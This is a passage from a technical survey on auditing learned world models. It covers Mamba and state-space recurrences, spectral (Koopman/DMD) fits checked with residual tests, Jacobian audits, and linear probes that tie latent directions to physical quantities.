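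| 13 × 13 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 45.9 | 55.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 6.0 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 67.7 |

In the largest maze, DreamerV3 had by far the lowest score but predicted images more accurately than TWISTER or R2I. Burchi and colleagues measured how closely predicted images matched real ones by their signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. The ratio was 25.0 for DreamerV3, 24.6 for TWISTER and 21.1 for R2I. After 400 million steps, R2I's score had doubled to 42.0, but its ratio had risen only to 21.7. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an agent's rollouts are accurate.

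Burchi and colleagues then let the agents keep training during each test episode, which raised R2I's score from 42.0 to 54.1 and its ratio to 26.0. This method freezes the encoder and decoder but updates the sequence model, so time constants an auditor reads before an episode may be out of date by its end.

Mamba-based models have had mixed results. *Drama* (Wang, Dusparic and colleagues, 2024) describes an Atari agent with a 7-million-parameter world model built on Mamba-2. The agent's mean score over 26 games was 105% of a human's, compared with 37% for a 12-million-parameter DreamerV3, 125% for the 200-million-parameter version and 127% for STORM, a transformer agent. Its median was 27%, compared with 49% for the large DreamerV3 and 58% for STORM. Mamba-2's advantage was clearer on long sequences. In a small grid world recorded as 1,664 tokens, it had an error of 14.2%, while a GRU had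 an error of 34.7%, with wide variation between runs, and a transformer ran out of memory.

Video is harder for a small hidden state. In *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models*, Po, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) showed models 400 frames of a maze walk and had them generate the walk in reverse. A transformer with access to every frame scored 32.6 decibels, and plain Mamba-2 scored 20.4. Adding attention over neighboring frames to Mamba-2 didn't help (19.3). Also giving each block of the image its own recurrence, which increased the total hidden state, raised the score to 30.8. The computation per frame stayed constant, but the model could not use information from further back than the length of its training sequences.

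*HaM-World* (2026) uses Mamba only as a memory, which summarizes the past for a nonlinear transition that partly follows a learned energy function. On the simulated task Cheetah Run, the agent scored 184.4 with Mamba, 121.1 with a GRU instead, and 59.2 with no memory. On Finger Spin, the corresponding scores were 254.0, 235.6 and 34.0. A transformer memory did worse than Mamba on all four tasks tested. These results are averages over three training runs. They support using Mamba as a memory but are not evidence for linear transitions, because the transition here is a neural network.

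None of these comparisons shows that the nonlinear functions are always necessary. In the robot benchmark from the previous section, Mondal and colleagues' fully linear model beat the state-space model on every dataset.

### Toggle switches and other hidden states

Suppose a single button opens a robot's gripper when it is closed and closes it when it is open. Let h be 1 for open and −1 for closed, and let u be 1 when the robot presses the button and 0 otherwise. The rule

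h' = (1 − 2u)h

tracks the gripper exactly. It is a bilinear transition with eigenvalue 1 when the robot leaves the button alone and −1 when it presses.

Standard Mamba layers cannot apply this rule, because their eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. If the robot presses at every step, the layer's input is constant, and the hidden state follows h' = ah + b with fixed a and b. If a is below 1, h moves steadily toward a limit and never alternates. If a = 1, the layer can count the presses, but later layers then have to tell odd counts from even ones, which gets harder as the count grows and eventually fails at finite precision. S4 allows negative and complex eigenvalues, but they are the same for every input. A fixed eigenvalue of −1 would flip h at each step whether or not the robot pressed.

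In 2024 Grazzi and colleagues proved that finite-precision linear recurrent models with only positive eigenvalues cannot solve parity for arbitrarily long sequences. They also found that Mamba could learn parity once they extended its eigenvalue range to include negative values.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves more broadly that S4 and Mamba, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can count. A toggle is in TC⁰, so the theorem does not rule it out. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the theorem does rule out composing long series of permutations, such as following a ball under five cups through a shuffle of any length. In the paper's experiments, S4 and Mamba struggled with state tracking.

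Negative eigenvalues alone do not solve the cup problem. A product of diagonal matrices is the same in any order, but swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* reports that a minimal change to the layers lets them learn state tracking. Among later designs, *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) keeps the recurrence linear, while *M²RNN* (2026) makes some recurrences nonlinear, which raised a hybrid language model's average accuracy on long-context tasks by up to 8 points. An auditor can no longer read a separate time constant for each hidden coordinate once a matrix mixes them, and a nonlinear recurrence has no fixed eigenvalues to examine.

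For a world model, the limit matters mostly for things out of view. If the camera shows the gripper, the encoder can get its position from the latest image, and in a rollout the predicted latent state can carry that position forward through the nonlinear loop. But the encoders of S4WM, R2I and Drama receive only the current image, so the recurrences have to store whether a light in another room is on. S4WM's success with keys is consistent with this, because a key count changes by addition, which a linear recurrence with eigenvalue 1 can follow. An auditor can test for the problem by toggling a hidden object more often than the training runs did, then checking what the model predicts when that object comes back into view.

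### What an auditor can still read

The most useful numbers are probably the time constants. In a diagonal layer with fixed matrices, an eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a time constant of about 100 steps. If the slowest coordinate across all layers has a time constant of 20 steps, the recurrences retain almost nothing from 500 steps ago, because e<sup>−25</sup> is about 10<sup>−11</sup>. Information could still have lasted that long by passing through the rollout loop. In Mamba the decay factors change with the input, so the auditor has to log them during a run and multiply them. Fifty steps at 0.99 retain 61% of a memory, but a single later step at 0.01 reduces that to 0.6% of the original.

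Within one layer, attribution is exact for a fixed input. Wang and colleagues write the output of a Mamba-2 layer as

y<sub>t</sub> = Σᵢ C<sub>t</sub>ᵀA<sub>t:i</sub>Bᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the input at step i and A<sub>t:i</sub> is the product of the factors applied after it. Each term is the contribution of one earlier input. *LaTIM* (2025) develops this kind of decomposition for Mamba and Mamba-2 language models, so that researchers can trace how one token affects another.

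However, the sum can be misleading, because in Mamba an input also sets the factors that multiply the existing hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is 5 and an input sets the factor to 0 and adds nothing. The state becomes 0. The sum assigns this input a contribution of zero, even though the state would still be 5 without it. To find an input's effect, an auditor has to change the input and run the layer again.

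Rerunning takes fairly little compute. Samsami and colleagues note that each new step of a rollout takes the same amount of compute however long the history is, whereas a transformer needs more as the history grows. Recurrent networks have the same property, and when Deng and colleagues tested both, the recurrent model produced rollouts faster than S4WM, although S4WM was the fastest to train. The steps have to run in order because each input depends on the previous prediction. A fully linear transition with known actions avoids that restriction.

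### Interventions on Mamba models

Most studies that test interpretations of Mamba by changing its activations are on language models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) identifies small sets of activation directions that act as bottlenecks and alters them while the model runs. The steered models consistently outperformed unsteered ones, which is good evidence that the directions affect behavior but doesn't establish what any of them represents. The paper also introduces Stable-Mamba, a redesigned model that performed best of all. It combines several changes that nobody tested separately, so it's hard to tell which of them matters.

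*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examines the state sink in Mamba models. At boundary tokens, such as the start of a text or a new line, the gate that controls Δ is unusually active, which anchors the hidden state. The sink is easy to detect. To find out which parts of the network cause it, the study compared the units that a probe picked out with the effects of intervening on them. In Mamba, single channels that the probe identified carried the causal effect, but in Mamba-2, at the level of whole heads, the probe's selection did not match the causal effect.

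The result suggests that in an audit of a Mamba-2 world model such as Drama, a probe may find a quantity in one head while the prediction depends on others. A label on a head therefore needs support from an intervention before it counts as an explanation.

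## Testing whether the fitted eigenvalues are genuine

Fitting a 64 × 64 matrix to a world model's rollouts always gives an auditor 64 eigenvalues, each with its own rate and frequency, but the fit alone doesn't show which of them describe the model. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* says that using all of them is a common mistake in published DMD work. The residual of an eigenpair (an eigenvalue and its eigenfunction) measures how far the pair is from satisfying the eigenvalue equation. In the guide's example, a simulated linear fluid flow, the fit returned 26 eigenvalues, but only three had residuals below 10⁻⁶.

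### Where false eigenvalues come from

The most common cause is a dictionary that leaves something out. Take a frictionless mass on a spring whose phase advances by 60 degrees per step, and suppose the dictionary contains only its position. If the data cover all phases of the swing evenly, least squares gives

next position ≈ 0.5 × position.

The fitted eigenvalue is 0.5, so an auditor would report strong friction where there is none. After three steps the fit predicts an eighth of the starting position, but the mass is at the opposite end of its swing. More data would give 0.5 again. Adding the velocity to the dictionary gives the correct pair of eigenvalues, which have absolute value 1 and angles of ±60 degrees.

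Adding functions to the dictionary does not always help. Mezić and colleagues define a spurious eigenvalue as a value outside the operator's true spectrum that the fitted eigenvalues approach as the dictionary grows, a problem known as spectral pollution. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (Herwig, Colbrook and colleagues, 2025) describes both this problem and spectral invisibility, in which the fit misses whole regions of the true spectrum.

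A fit can produce false eigenvalues and miss the entire true spectrum. Both errors occur with Arnold's cat map, a standard model of chaos that shears a square and reassembles the pieces. One can choose a sequence of wave patterns on the square so that each step of the map turns every pattern into the next, without end. A matrix fitted to the first 20 patterns moves each of the first 19 along by one place. The twentieth turns into a pattern outside the dictionary, which the fit replaces with zero. All 20 fitted eigenvalues are therefore zero, and they would still be zero with 2,000 patterns. The true spectrum is the circle of complex numbers with absolute value 1, which does not include zero.

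This matrix is also an extreme case of a non-normal operator, whose eigenvalues can be very sensitive to small errors. If rounding changes the entry that links the last pattern to the first by 10<sup>−10</sup>, the absolute values of the eigenvalues jump from 0 to 0.32.

Sensor noise usually makes modes seem to decay faster than they do. Suppose a quantity such as energy never changes during a run but differs between runs, and the noise has a tenth of the signal's variance. Least squares then gives an eigenvalue of 0.91 instead of 1, which implies a loss of about 60% in ten steps.

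Mezić and colleagues point out that a single trajectory reveals only the eigenvalues on the attractor, the set of states where the system settles. For example, a log of a robot walking steadily can't show how fast it recovers from a stumble.

### Residual DMD step by step

An eigenpair of the fitted matrix always satisfies the fitted matrix's own equation, so checking it against that matrix proves nothing. Residual DMD, which Colbrook and Townsend introduced in 2021, checks it against the recorded next states. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022), in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, set out the procedure:

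1. Evaluate the N dictionary functions on M snapshot pairs. Put the values at the first snapshots in an M × N matrix Ψ<sub>X</sub> and the values one step later in Ψ<sub>Y</sub>.
2. Compute three N × N matrices, G = Ψ<sub>X</sub>\*Ψ<sub>X</sub>/M, A = Ψ<sub>X</sub>\*Ψ<sub>Y</sub>/M and L = Ψ<sub>Y</sub>\*Ψ<sub>Y</sub>/M, where the star means transpose and complex conjugate. (Unequal weights can replace the 1/M.)
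3. Solve Av = λGv for the eigenvalues λ and coefficient vectors v. These are the eigenpairs that extended DMD already gives.
4. Compute the relative residual of each pair.
5. Discard the pairs whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance, and report the others with their residuals.

The residual is the square root of

res² = v\*(L − λA\* − λ̄A + |λ|²G)v / v\*Gv,

where λ̄ is the complex conjugate of λ. Let g be the observable with coefficients v.

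- v\*Lv is the mean squared size of g one step later, as recorded.
- |λ|²v\*Gv is the mean squared size of λg, the prediction.
- The two terms with A subtract the overlap between the recorded values and the prediction.
- Dividing by v\*Gv, the mean squared size of g before the step, makes the result independent of the scale of g.

The numerator is therefore the average of |g(next state) − λg(state)|² over the data. The fit needs only G and A, which capture the part of the next value that the dictionary can express, while L also captures the part outside the dictionary.

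For the spring, G = 0.5, A = 0.25 and L = 0.5. The numerator for λ = 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Dividing by G gives 0.75, and the residual is the square root of that, 0.87. With the velocity included, both residuals are zero.

As the amount of data grows, every eigenvalue that passes a tolerance of ε ends up in the operator's ε-pseudospectrum, the set of values that can become part of the spectrum when the operator is perturbed by at most ε. The eigenvalues that pass are then within ε of the true spectrum if the operator is normal, but can be much further away if it is not.

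The test takes no more computation than the fit, but it can fail without warning when the dictionary is about as large as the data set. With 512 latent coordinates and 512 snapshot pairs, least squares can generally fit the data exactly, so every residual is zero even if the data are random numbers. Colbrook and colleagues avoid this by choosing the dictionary with one set of snapshots and computing residuals on another. The risk is real for neural networks because their hidden states can be large. Zhang and colleagues used the residual test to remove spurious eigenvalues from their fits to language models, including a 7-billion-parameter model whose hidden states have 3,584 coordinates.

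Noise sets a lower limit on the residual. If the sensor noise is 1% of the signal, even a true mode that never decays has a residual of about 0.014. A world model's transition has no sensor noise, so an auditor can use a stricter tolerance for it, unless the latent state has a random part.

Discarding bad pairs doesn't recover missing ones, as *ResKoopNet* (2025) points out, and for the cat map it would discard every pair. Colbrook and colleagues therefore also scan a grid of complex numbers and find the smallest residual that any combination of the dictionary functions can achieve at each one. This smallest residual is 0.15 everywhere on the true circle with the 20 wave patterns, and 0.03 with 100. So the dictionary contains good approximate eigenfunctions, even though it gave only false eigenvalues.

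An eigenvalue with a large residual can still be meaningful. Herwig and colleagues studied a chaotic system whose eigenvalues are known exactly but whose eigenfunctions lie outside the usual space of observables with a finite mean square, and found that these eigenvalues still influenced the fit. Whether an eigenvalue counts as genuine therefore depends partly on which functions one allows.

### From a residual to an audit statement

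If the Koopman operator never enlarges observables and the mode does not grow, the nε error bound from the section on linearizability can be used to estimate how many steps ahead a given residual guarantees accurate predictions. With a residual of 0.01, the bound is 10% of the observable's typical size after ten steps, 50% after 50 and 100% after 100, so the residual guarantees little about accuracy beyond some tens of steps.

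The error bound exceeds the prediction sooner for decaying modes, because the predicted value shrinks. For an eigenvalue of 0.9 and a residual of 0.01, this happens after 23 steps. The actual error may be much smaller, since the bound assumes that the errors never cancel.

The condition on the operator holds for data from a long run that has settled, because the mean squared size of an observable then stays the same from step to step. It can fail for other data. *Trustworthy Koopman Operator Learning* (2026) notes that many operators with spectral radius 1 can still enlarge an observable in one step, and derives multi-step error bounds for these operators from the same snapshot matrices.

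Residuals also depend on the sampling rate. If the sensor reads the spring's position 100 times as often, the phase advances by only 0.6 degrees per step. Position alone then has an eigenvalue of 0.99995 and a residual of 0.0105, which looks excellent, but the model predicts almost no movement. The bound reaches 100% after about 95 steps, when the mass has completed 57 degrees of its cycle. An auditor should therefore convert the horizon into seconds before judging a residual, and should not reuse a tolerance at a different sampling rate.

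The choice of test states can matter as much. In the first section, fitting the two-variable system without x₁² to two runs gave an eigenvalue of 0.630 for x₂. This eigenpair has a residual of only 0.04 on those runs, although its ten-step prediction was about four times too small. The large early values of x₂ dominate the average, so the residual barely reflects the poor fit later on. On states spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both variables, the same eigenpair has a residual of 0.27.

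The published method does not account for actions. In a world model, an auditor can hold the action fixed and repeat the test for several actions. If the fit has the form z' ≈ Az + Bu, the auditor can instead subtract the fitted effect Bu from each recorded next state before computing the residuals.

A complete statement might then read: "With the motors off, over the states in the test recordings, the model predicts an oscillation with a period of 40 steps. Its residual is 0.005, so the error bound reaches 10% after 20 steps."

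### Dictionaries trained to pass the test

If the dictionary causes the problem, a developer can train one that keeps the residuals small. In *Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation*, Coote and Colbrook (2026) trained small neural networks as dictionary functions. Their loss is the mean squared residual over all the eigenpairs plus a penalty on the condition number of the dictionary's values on the data. A high condition number means that some functions are nearly linear combinations of others, which makes the fit unstable. The penalty starts at a condition number of 1,000.

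They compared the trained dictionaries with fixed ones on three simulated systems and on monthly sea-surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific from 1981 to 2026, reduced to 5 or 10 components. The one-step errors below are squared errors divided by the total squared size. The last column is the root-mean-square residual, calculated from the reported losses.

| System | One-step error, fixed dictionary | One-step error, trained dictionary | Residual, trained dictionary |
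|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.62 | 0.00050 | 0.24 |
| Undamped oscillator | 0.0049 | 0.000085 | 0.10 |
| Duffing oscillator | 0.0021 | 0.00012 | 0.17 |
| Sea temperature, 5 components | 0.22 | 0.043 | 0.40 |
| Sea temperature, 10 components | 0.35 | 0.057 | 0.46 |

The undamped oscillator is exactly linear and its true eigenvalues all have absolute value 1, but the fixed dictionary of 36 functions produced several spurious eigenvalues inside the unit circle. Training the dictionary removed them, and it greatly reduced the number of spurious eigenvalues for the pendulum and the Duffing oscillator.

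The improvement in one-step error is harder to interpret, because each dictionary predicts its own functions. For the 10-component temperature data, the trained dictionary has three functions and the fixed one has 66, so the two errors measure performance on different tasks. The loss also doesn't require the dictionary to contain anything an auditor cares about, such as the pendulum's angle.

The residuals are still large by the standard of the previous section. With a residual of 0.24, the bound for a pendulum mode passes 100% at the fifth step. That residual is an average over all the eigenpairs, and some have much smaller residuals, so an auditor would still have to discard the worst.

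### What a larger latent space does

Developers often enlarge the latent state to improve predictions, and each added coordinate adds an eigenvalue. In *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability*, Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara (2026) tested the effect using six chaotic systems and latent states 1 to 16 times the size of the input.

They trained two versions of a Koopman autoencoder, each in two alternating stages. The first stage trained the encoder and decoder to reconstruct the input, and the second froze the decoder and adjusted the encoder to improve the linear dynamics. In the second stage, one version minimized the one-step prediction error in latent coordinates and the other minimized the mean squared residual of the eigenpairs.

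The table shows how long predictions stayed usable, meaning their error was below half a standard deviation. The unit is the Lyapunov time, in which a tiny error grows about 2.7 times. Each cell gives the mean over five training runs, first for the smallest latent state and then for the largest.

| System | Latent size | Trained on prediction error | Trained on residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler | 30 → 480 | 0.16 → 0.42 | 0.26 → 0.68 |
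| Lorenz-63 | 30 → 480 | 0.19 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 1.01 |
| Duffing, with periodic forcing | 30 → 480 | 0.11 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 1.46 |
| Mackey–Glass | 30 → 480 | 0.07 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.92 |
| Lorenz-96 | 40 → 640 | 0.09 → 0.22 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 64 → 1,024 | 0.25 → 0.50 | 0.27 → 0.61 |

A larger latent space helped both versions. From the smallest size to the largest, the median rollout error fell by 10% to 76% with residual training and by 2% to 52% with prediction training. The error fell at every increase in size on four systems with residual training, but on only one with prediction training. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the prediction-trained model hardly improved until the last doubling, when its error dropped from about 1.1 to 0.68.

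At the largest size, the prediction-trained models had many eigenvalues in regions where no combination of their latent coordinates had a small residual. Some of these eigenvalues lay outside the unit circle, where modes grow. Yet one-step error had fallen on all six systems as the latent size increased, so a developer who tracked only that error would have missed the problem. Rollouts with the full matrix diverged, so Sakata and colleagues kept only the directions that held 99.9% of the variance. The prediction-trained figures in the table come from these reduced matrices.

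The eigenvalues of the residual-trained models lay mostly where residuals were small. The models were trained to achieve this, so their longer usable predictions are stronger evidence. Sakata and colleagues plotted eigenvalues only for the largest latent state, so it is unclear whether the number of spurious eigenvalues grows with the size of the latent state.

On the two systems with the most variables, Lorenz-96 and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, small residuals did not ensure accurate rollouts. Both versions distorted the pattern within 0.6 Lyapunov times, even though the residual-trained eigenvalues were in regions where residuals were small. A rollout also depends on the decoder and on errors that the matrix carries from one step to the next. None of the systems had an agent choosing actions.

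### Auditing local dynamics with a Jacobian

A network can predict accurately and still respond wrongly to small changes in its input. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a correct function of x changes the function's value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. An auditor needs an accurate slope to tell what would happen if the starting state were slightly different.

*Spectral Audit of In-Context Operator Networks* (Gao, Yang and Karniadakis, 2026) tested such responses in transformers that predict how a physical field changes. Each prompt contained five example pairs of an initial field and the resulting later field, all generated with the same hidden parameter, such as a speed or a viscosity. The network had to infer the parameter's effect and predict the outcome for a sixth initial field.

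They differentiated the output with respect to the sixth field to get the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in output for any small change in input. They then applied the Jacobian to waves of increasing frequency and measured how strongly it amplified or damped each one and which other frequencies it excited. They compared these results with the derivative of the true equation's solution.

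The three equations were advection, which moves a field without changing its shape; Burgers' equation, which combines wave steepening with viscosity; and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes two phases separating. Inside the training range, the networks mostly reproduced the right local behavior, including viscous damping and the growth of small disturbances near an unstable state.

The networks failed most clearly at high frequencies. Advection should preserve a wave of any frequency, but the networks' response faded towards zero beyond the frequencies in the training data. A network trained on fields with eight frequencies also shifted waves of higher frequency by the wrong amount. Test fields with only those eight frequencies would not reveal this.

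Gao and colleagues also trained a network on inconsistent Burgers prompts, in which the examples and the query had different viscosities. Its Jacobian was wrong even on consistent prompts where its predictions were still partly accurate. But its prediction error also rose, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the advection result that a network can have accurate outputs and wrong dynamics.

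A Jacobian is a different object from a Koopman matrix. It describes small changes around one state and has to be recalculated for every other state, whereas a Koopman fit uses one matrix for all states and can describe large movements. In the two-variable system, the Jacobian at (x₁, x₂) is

| | change in x₁ | change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| change in next x₁ | 0.9 | 0 |
| change in next x₂ | 0.62x₁ | 0.5 |

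The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5 at every state, so they don't include the slow mode with eigenvalue 0.81, which dominates x₂ after a few steps. But automatic differentiation computes the Jacobian directly from the network, without a dictionary, so there is no spectral pollution.

Gao and colleagues could check their Jacobians because they knew the true equations. To do the same for a robot, an auditor would usually need a simulator that can restart from slightly different states. An auditor without one can still use the Jacobian to see what effects the agent's model predicts small changes will have.

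### The order of checks

An auditor can run the cheapest and most decisive checks first:

1. **Multi-step error on held-out runs.** Keep back whole runs, because neighboring steps in one run are too similar to count as independent. Roll the fitted matrix forward from many starts and record the error at each horizon in physical units or, if no readout exists yet, relative to the spread of each latent coordinate. A low one-step error is not enough, as the prediction-trained models of Sakata and colleagues show.
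2. **Comparison with predicting no change.** If a latent state changes by 1% per step, repeating the last value already gives a one-step error of 1%. A matrix with an error of 0.9% has learned very little. Compare the two at every horizon the audit will cover.
3. **Residuals on held-out pairs.** Use many more pairs than dictionary functions, drawn from the situations the agent will meet. Discard eigenpairs above the tolerance, then repeat the multi-step test with those that remain, since removing modes can also remove something the prediction needs. A scan of the pseudospectrum can show whether the fit missed any.
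4. **Stability of the spectrum.** Refit the matrix on random selections of whole runs, and again with a somewhat larger and a somewhat smaller dictionary. Reject eigenvalues that move by more than the audit can tolerate. Staying put is weaker evidence, because the spring's false eigenvalue of 0.5 would survive any amount of resampling, and Coote and Colbrook warn that a wrong spectrum can look stable across dictionaries too.

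## Tying latent directions to physical quantities with probes

An eigenvalue that passes all these checks still doesn't show which physical quantity its mode describes. A mode that shrinks by 10% per step could describe a sliding block slowing down, a battery draining or a camera adjusting to the light. The eigenvalues also don't depend on the choice of latent coordinates. If a developer replaces every latent state z with Cz, where C is an invertible matrix, the transition matrix A becomes CAC⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues therefore can't show where in the latent state the model represents a speed or a height, or whether it represents one at all.

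A linear probe is a linear regression from latent states to a physical quantity whose true value the auditor knows, usually from a simulator or extra sensors. Its weights w define a direction in latent space, which the auditor can label with that quantity.

### Fitting a probe

The usual method is ridge regression. For recorded latent states zᵢ and true values yᵢ, it finds the weights w and constant c that minimize

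Σᵢ (w·zᵢ + c − yᵢ)² + α‖w‖².

The last term penalizes large weights to stabilize the fit. An angle needs two probes, one for its sine and one for its cosine, because the raw value jumps from 180 to −180 degrees during a smooth turn.

The probe's score is its R² on held-out recordings, which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than the average value, and negative for worse ones. As in the earlier tests, the held-out recordings should be whole episodes. A random split of frames is especially misleading if the quantity is constant within an episode, such as the mass of a block, because the probe could score well just by identifying the episode.

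In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) followed this protocol with three video generators and 200 simulated videos per scenario. They split the data by video and set the penalty and feature scaling using only the training videos. When they shuffled the labels between videos and refitted every probe, the average R² fell to −0.056, so the procedure itself was not producing the high scores.

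Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test whether a flexible probe is computing the quantity by itself, which shuffled labels do not show. A control task replaces the real quantity with an arbitrary one. For example, an auditor could divide a robot's floor into squares, give each a random number, and train the probe to output the number of the square the robot is in. If the probe does nearly as well on this task as on the real quantity, its score is weak evidence about the network.

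The same probe should also be run on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed why in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, using recordings from a real robot arm. A probe on an untrained network that received the force sensor's readings predicted the current force with an R² of 0.91. The R² was 0.88 after the network was trained to predict future images, poses and forces, and −0.16 after it was trained with the same inputs but only visual targets. Training on all three targets therefore kept force information that the probe could already recover from the untrained network.

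| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Linear probe scores well, controls and baselines do not | The quantity is a direction in latent space, and the auditor can combine it with a linear operator |
| Only a small nonlinear probe scores well | The information is present but not as a single direction |
| Both probes fail | The quantity may be missing, hidden from the sensors, or nearly constant in the recordings |
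| Probe on the raw input scores as well | The result does not show that the network computed the quantity |
| Probe scores well on shuffled labels | The split or the fitting procedure is faulty |

When both probes fail, a separate network trained on the raw observations can help find out why. If it can't recover the quantity either, the sensors are the more likely cause.

### Combining a probe with an operator

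Suppose the transition is z' = Az and A has a full set of eigenvectors r₁, r₂ and so on. Write the start state as z₀ = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …, where aᵢ is the amount of mode i at the start. Each step multiplies that amount by λᵢ, so the predicted quantity after k steps, apart from the constant c, is

w·zₖ = λ₁ᵏ(w·r₁)a₁ + λ₂ᵏ(w·r₂)a₂ + …

The number w·rᵢ is the quantity's weight on mode i. An action's contribution Bu splits into modes in the same way, and each part is multiplied by its mode's eigenvalue once per remaining step.

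Take the two-variable system from the first section, but suppose a network has learned the mixed coordinates

p = x₁ + x₂, q = x₁ − x₂, s = x₁² + x₂.

The eigenvalues are still 0.9, 0.81 and 0.5, and none of the coordinates is x₂. A probe for x₂ finds w = (0.5, −0.5, 0), because half of p − q equals x₂. From the start x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, the formula gives:

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector (p, q, s) | Weight of x₂ | Amount at start | Contribution to x₂ at step 10 |
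|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.81 | (1, −1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.002 |

The probe shows that the slowest mode, with eigenvalue 0.9, contributes nothing to x₂. An auditor with only the eigenvalues might have guessed that this mode dominates every long prediction.

A small probe error can become large at long horizons. Suppose the probe for x₂ actually estimates x₂ + 0.05x₁. At the start it is wrong by less than 2%. But x₁ decays more slowly than x₂, so the error reaches 14% of the true value after ten steps and exceeds the true value after 30. The auditor should therefore also test the probe on latent states the model has rolled forward, at every horizon the audit covers.

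The split into modes is also hard to interpret when two eigenvectors are nearly parallel. With z₁' = 0.9z₁ + z₂ and z₂' = 0.89z₂, the start (0, 1) gives

z₁ = 100(0.9ᵏ) − 100(0.89ᵏ).

The quantity starts at zero, but the formula splits it into two contributions of size 100 that cancel. In such cases it is better to report the sum of the two modes, as one would anyway for a complex pair.

The auditor can split a nonlinear probe's output into modes only after adding that output to the list of observables and refitting the operator. The new eigenpairs then have to pass the residual tests.

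### The Othello experiments

Much of the current interest in probing world models goes back to *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Small nonlinear probes were wrong on less than 2% of squares at the best layer, while linear probes were wrong on more than 20%.

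They also tested whether the network used this board. They changed its activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped, then let the network continue. It mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have reached that position.

In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, linear probes were about 99% accurate. No fixed direction can represent "black", because black is the player about to move on one turn and the opponent on the next. Adding a vector along the probe's direction flipped a disc in the network's representation and changed the predicted moves accordingly.

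A failed linear probe may mean that the auditor chose the wrong version of the quantity. For example, a robot's model might represent a cup's position relative to the gripper rather than to the room.

### LeWorldModel's probes

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel in three of its four environments. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block; in TwoRoom, an agent moves through a door to a target; and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. They compared LeWorldModel with PLDM, which also learns its encoder from pixels, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. The table shows the correlation between the linear probe's estimate and the true value.

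| Quantity | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, block position | 0.986 | 0.938 | 0.997 |
| Push-T, block angle | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.979 |
| TwoRoom, agent position | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.824 |
| Cube, cube position | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| Cube, cube yaw | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Cube, gripper yaw | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.828 |
| Cube, joint velocity | 0.095 | 0.115 | 0.763 |

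An auditor of LeWorldModel could label positions with some confidence, but not rotations or speeds in the cube task. A nonlinear probe raised the correlation for the cube's yaw only to 0.164. The correlation may be low partly because a plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn.

The figures for DINO-WM overstate its probes' accuracy because correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. The linear probe's squared error for gripper yaw was 3.3, compared with about 1 for the other two models, whose probes found almost nothing. The joint-velocity result is also suspect because the encoder gets one still image at a time, which doesn't show motion. The probe presumably relies on patterns in how the scripted controller moved the arm during data collection, so it might fail when another agent moves the arm.

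In TwoRoom, LeWorldModel's linear probe matches PLDM's and is far better than DINO-WM's, but the other two models plan better. *PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) quotes success rates of 97% for PLDM and 100% for DINO-WM from the original study, and reports 83% for LeWorldModel from its own runs. Maes and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from something other than missing information, such as the transition or the planner. DINO-WM also encodes the position fully, but not linearly. A nonlinear probe recovers it with a correlation of 0.999, and the planner does not require a linear encoding.

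### What decides whether a quantity is readable

Tan and colleagues studied this question in PokeWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They trained small world models with different inputs and prediction targets. Stiffness barely affects an object's motion but strongly affects the force at contact.

| Model's use of touch | R² for stiffness |
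|---|---|
| None | −0.03 |
| Input only | −0.01 |
| Prediction target only | 0.43 |
| Input and prediction target, with finger position and velocity | 0.50 |
| Network trained directly on the same inputs to estimate stiffness | 0.78 |

The quantity therefore became readable only when the model had to predict the sensor's future readings, not when it merely received the sensor as input. Adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead to the next-step prediction also helped, raising R² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64 in one setting and from 0.11 to 0.35 in another. Velocity has little effect on the next frame, but its effect becomes large by sixteen frames later.

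Based on these results, developers can make a model easier to audit fairly directly by including the quantities an auditor will need among its prediction targets. The models had only about five million parameters, and larger ones may represent more of these quantities without being trained to predict them.

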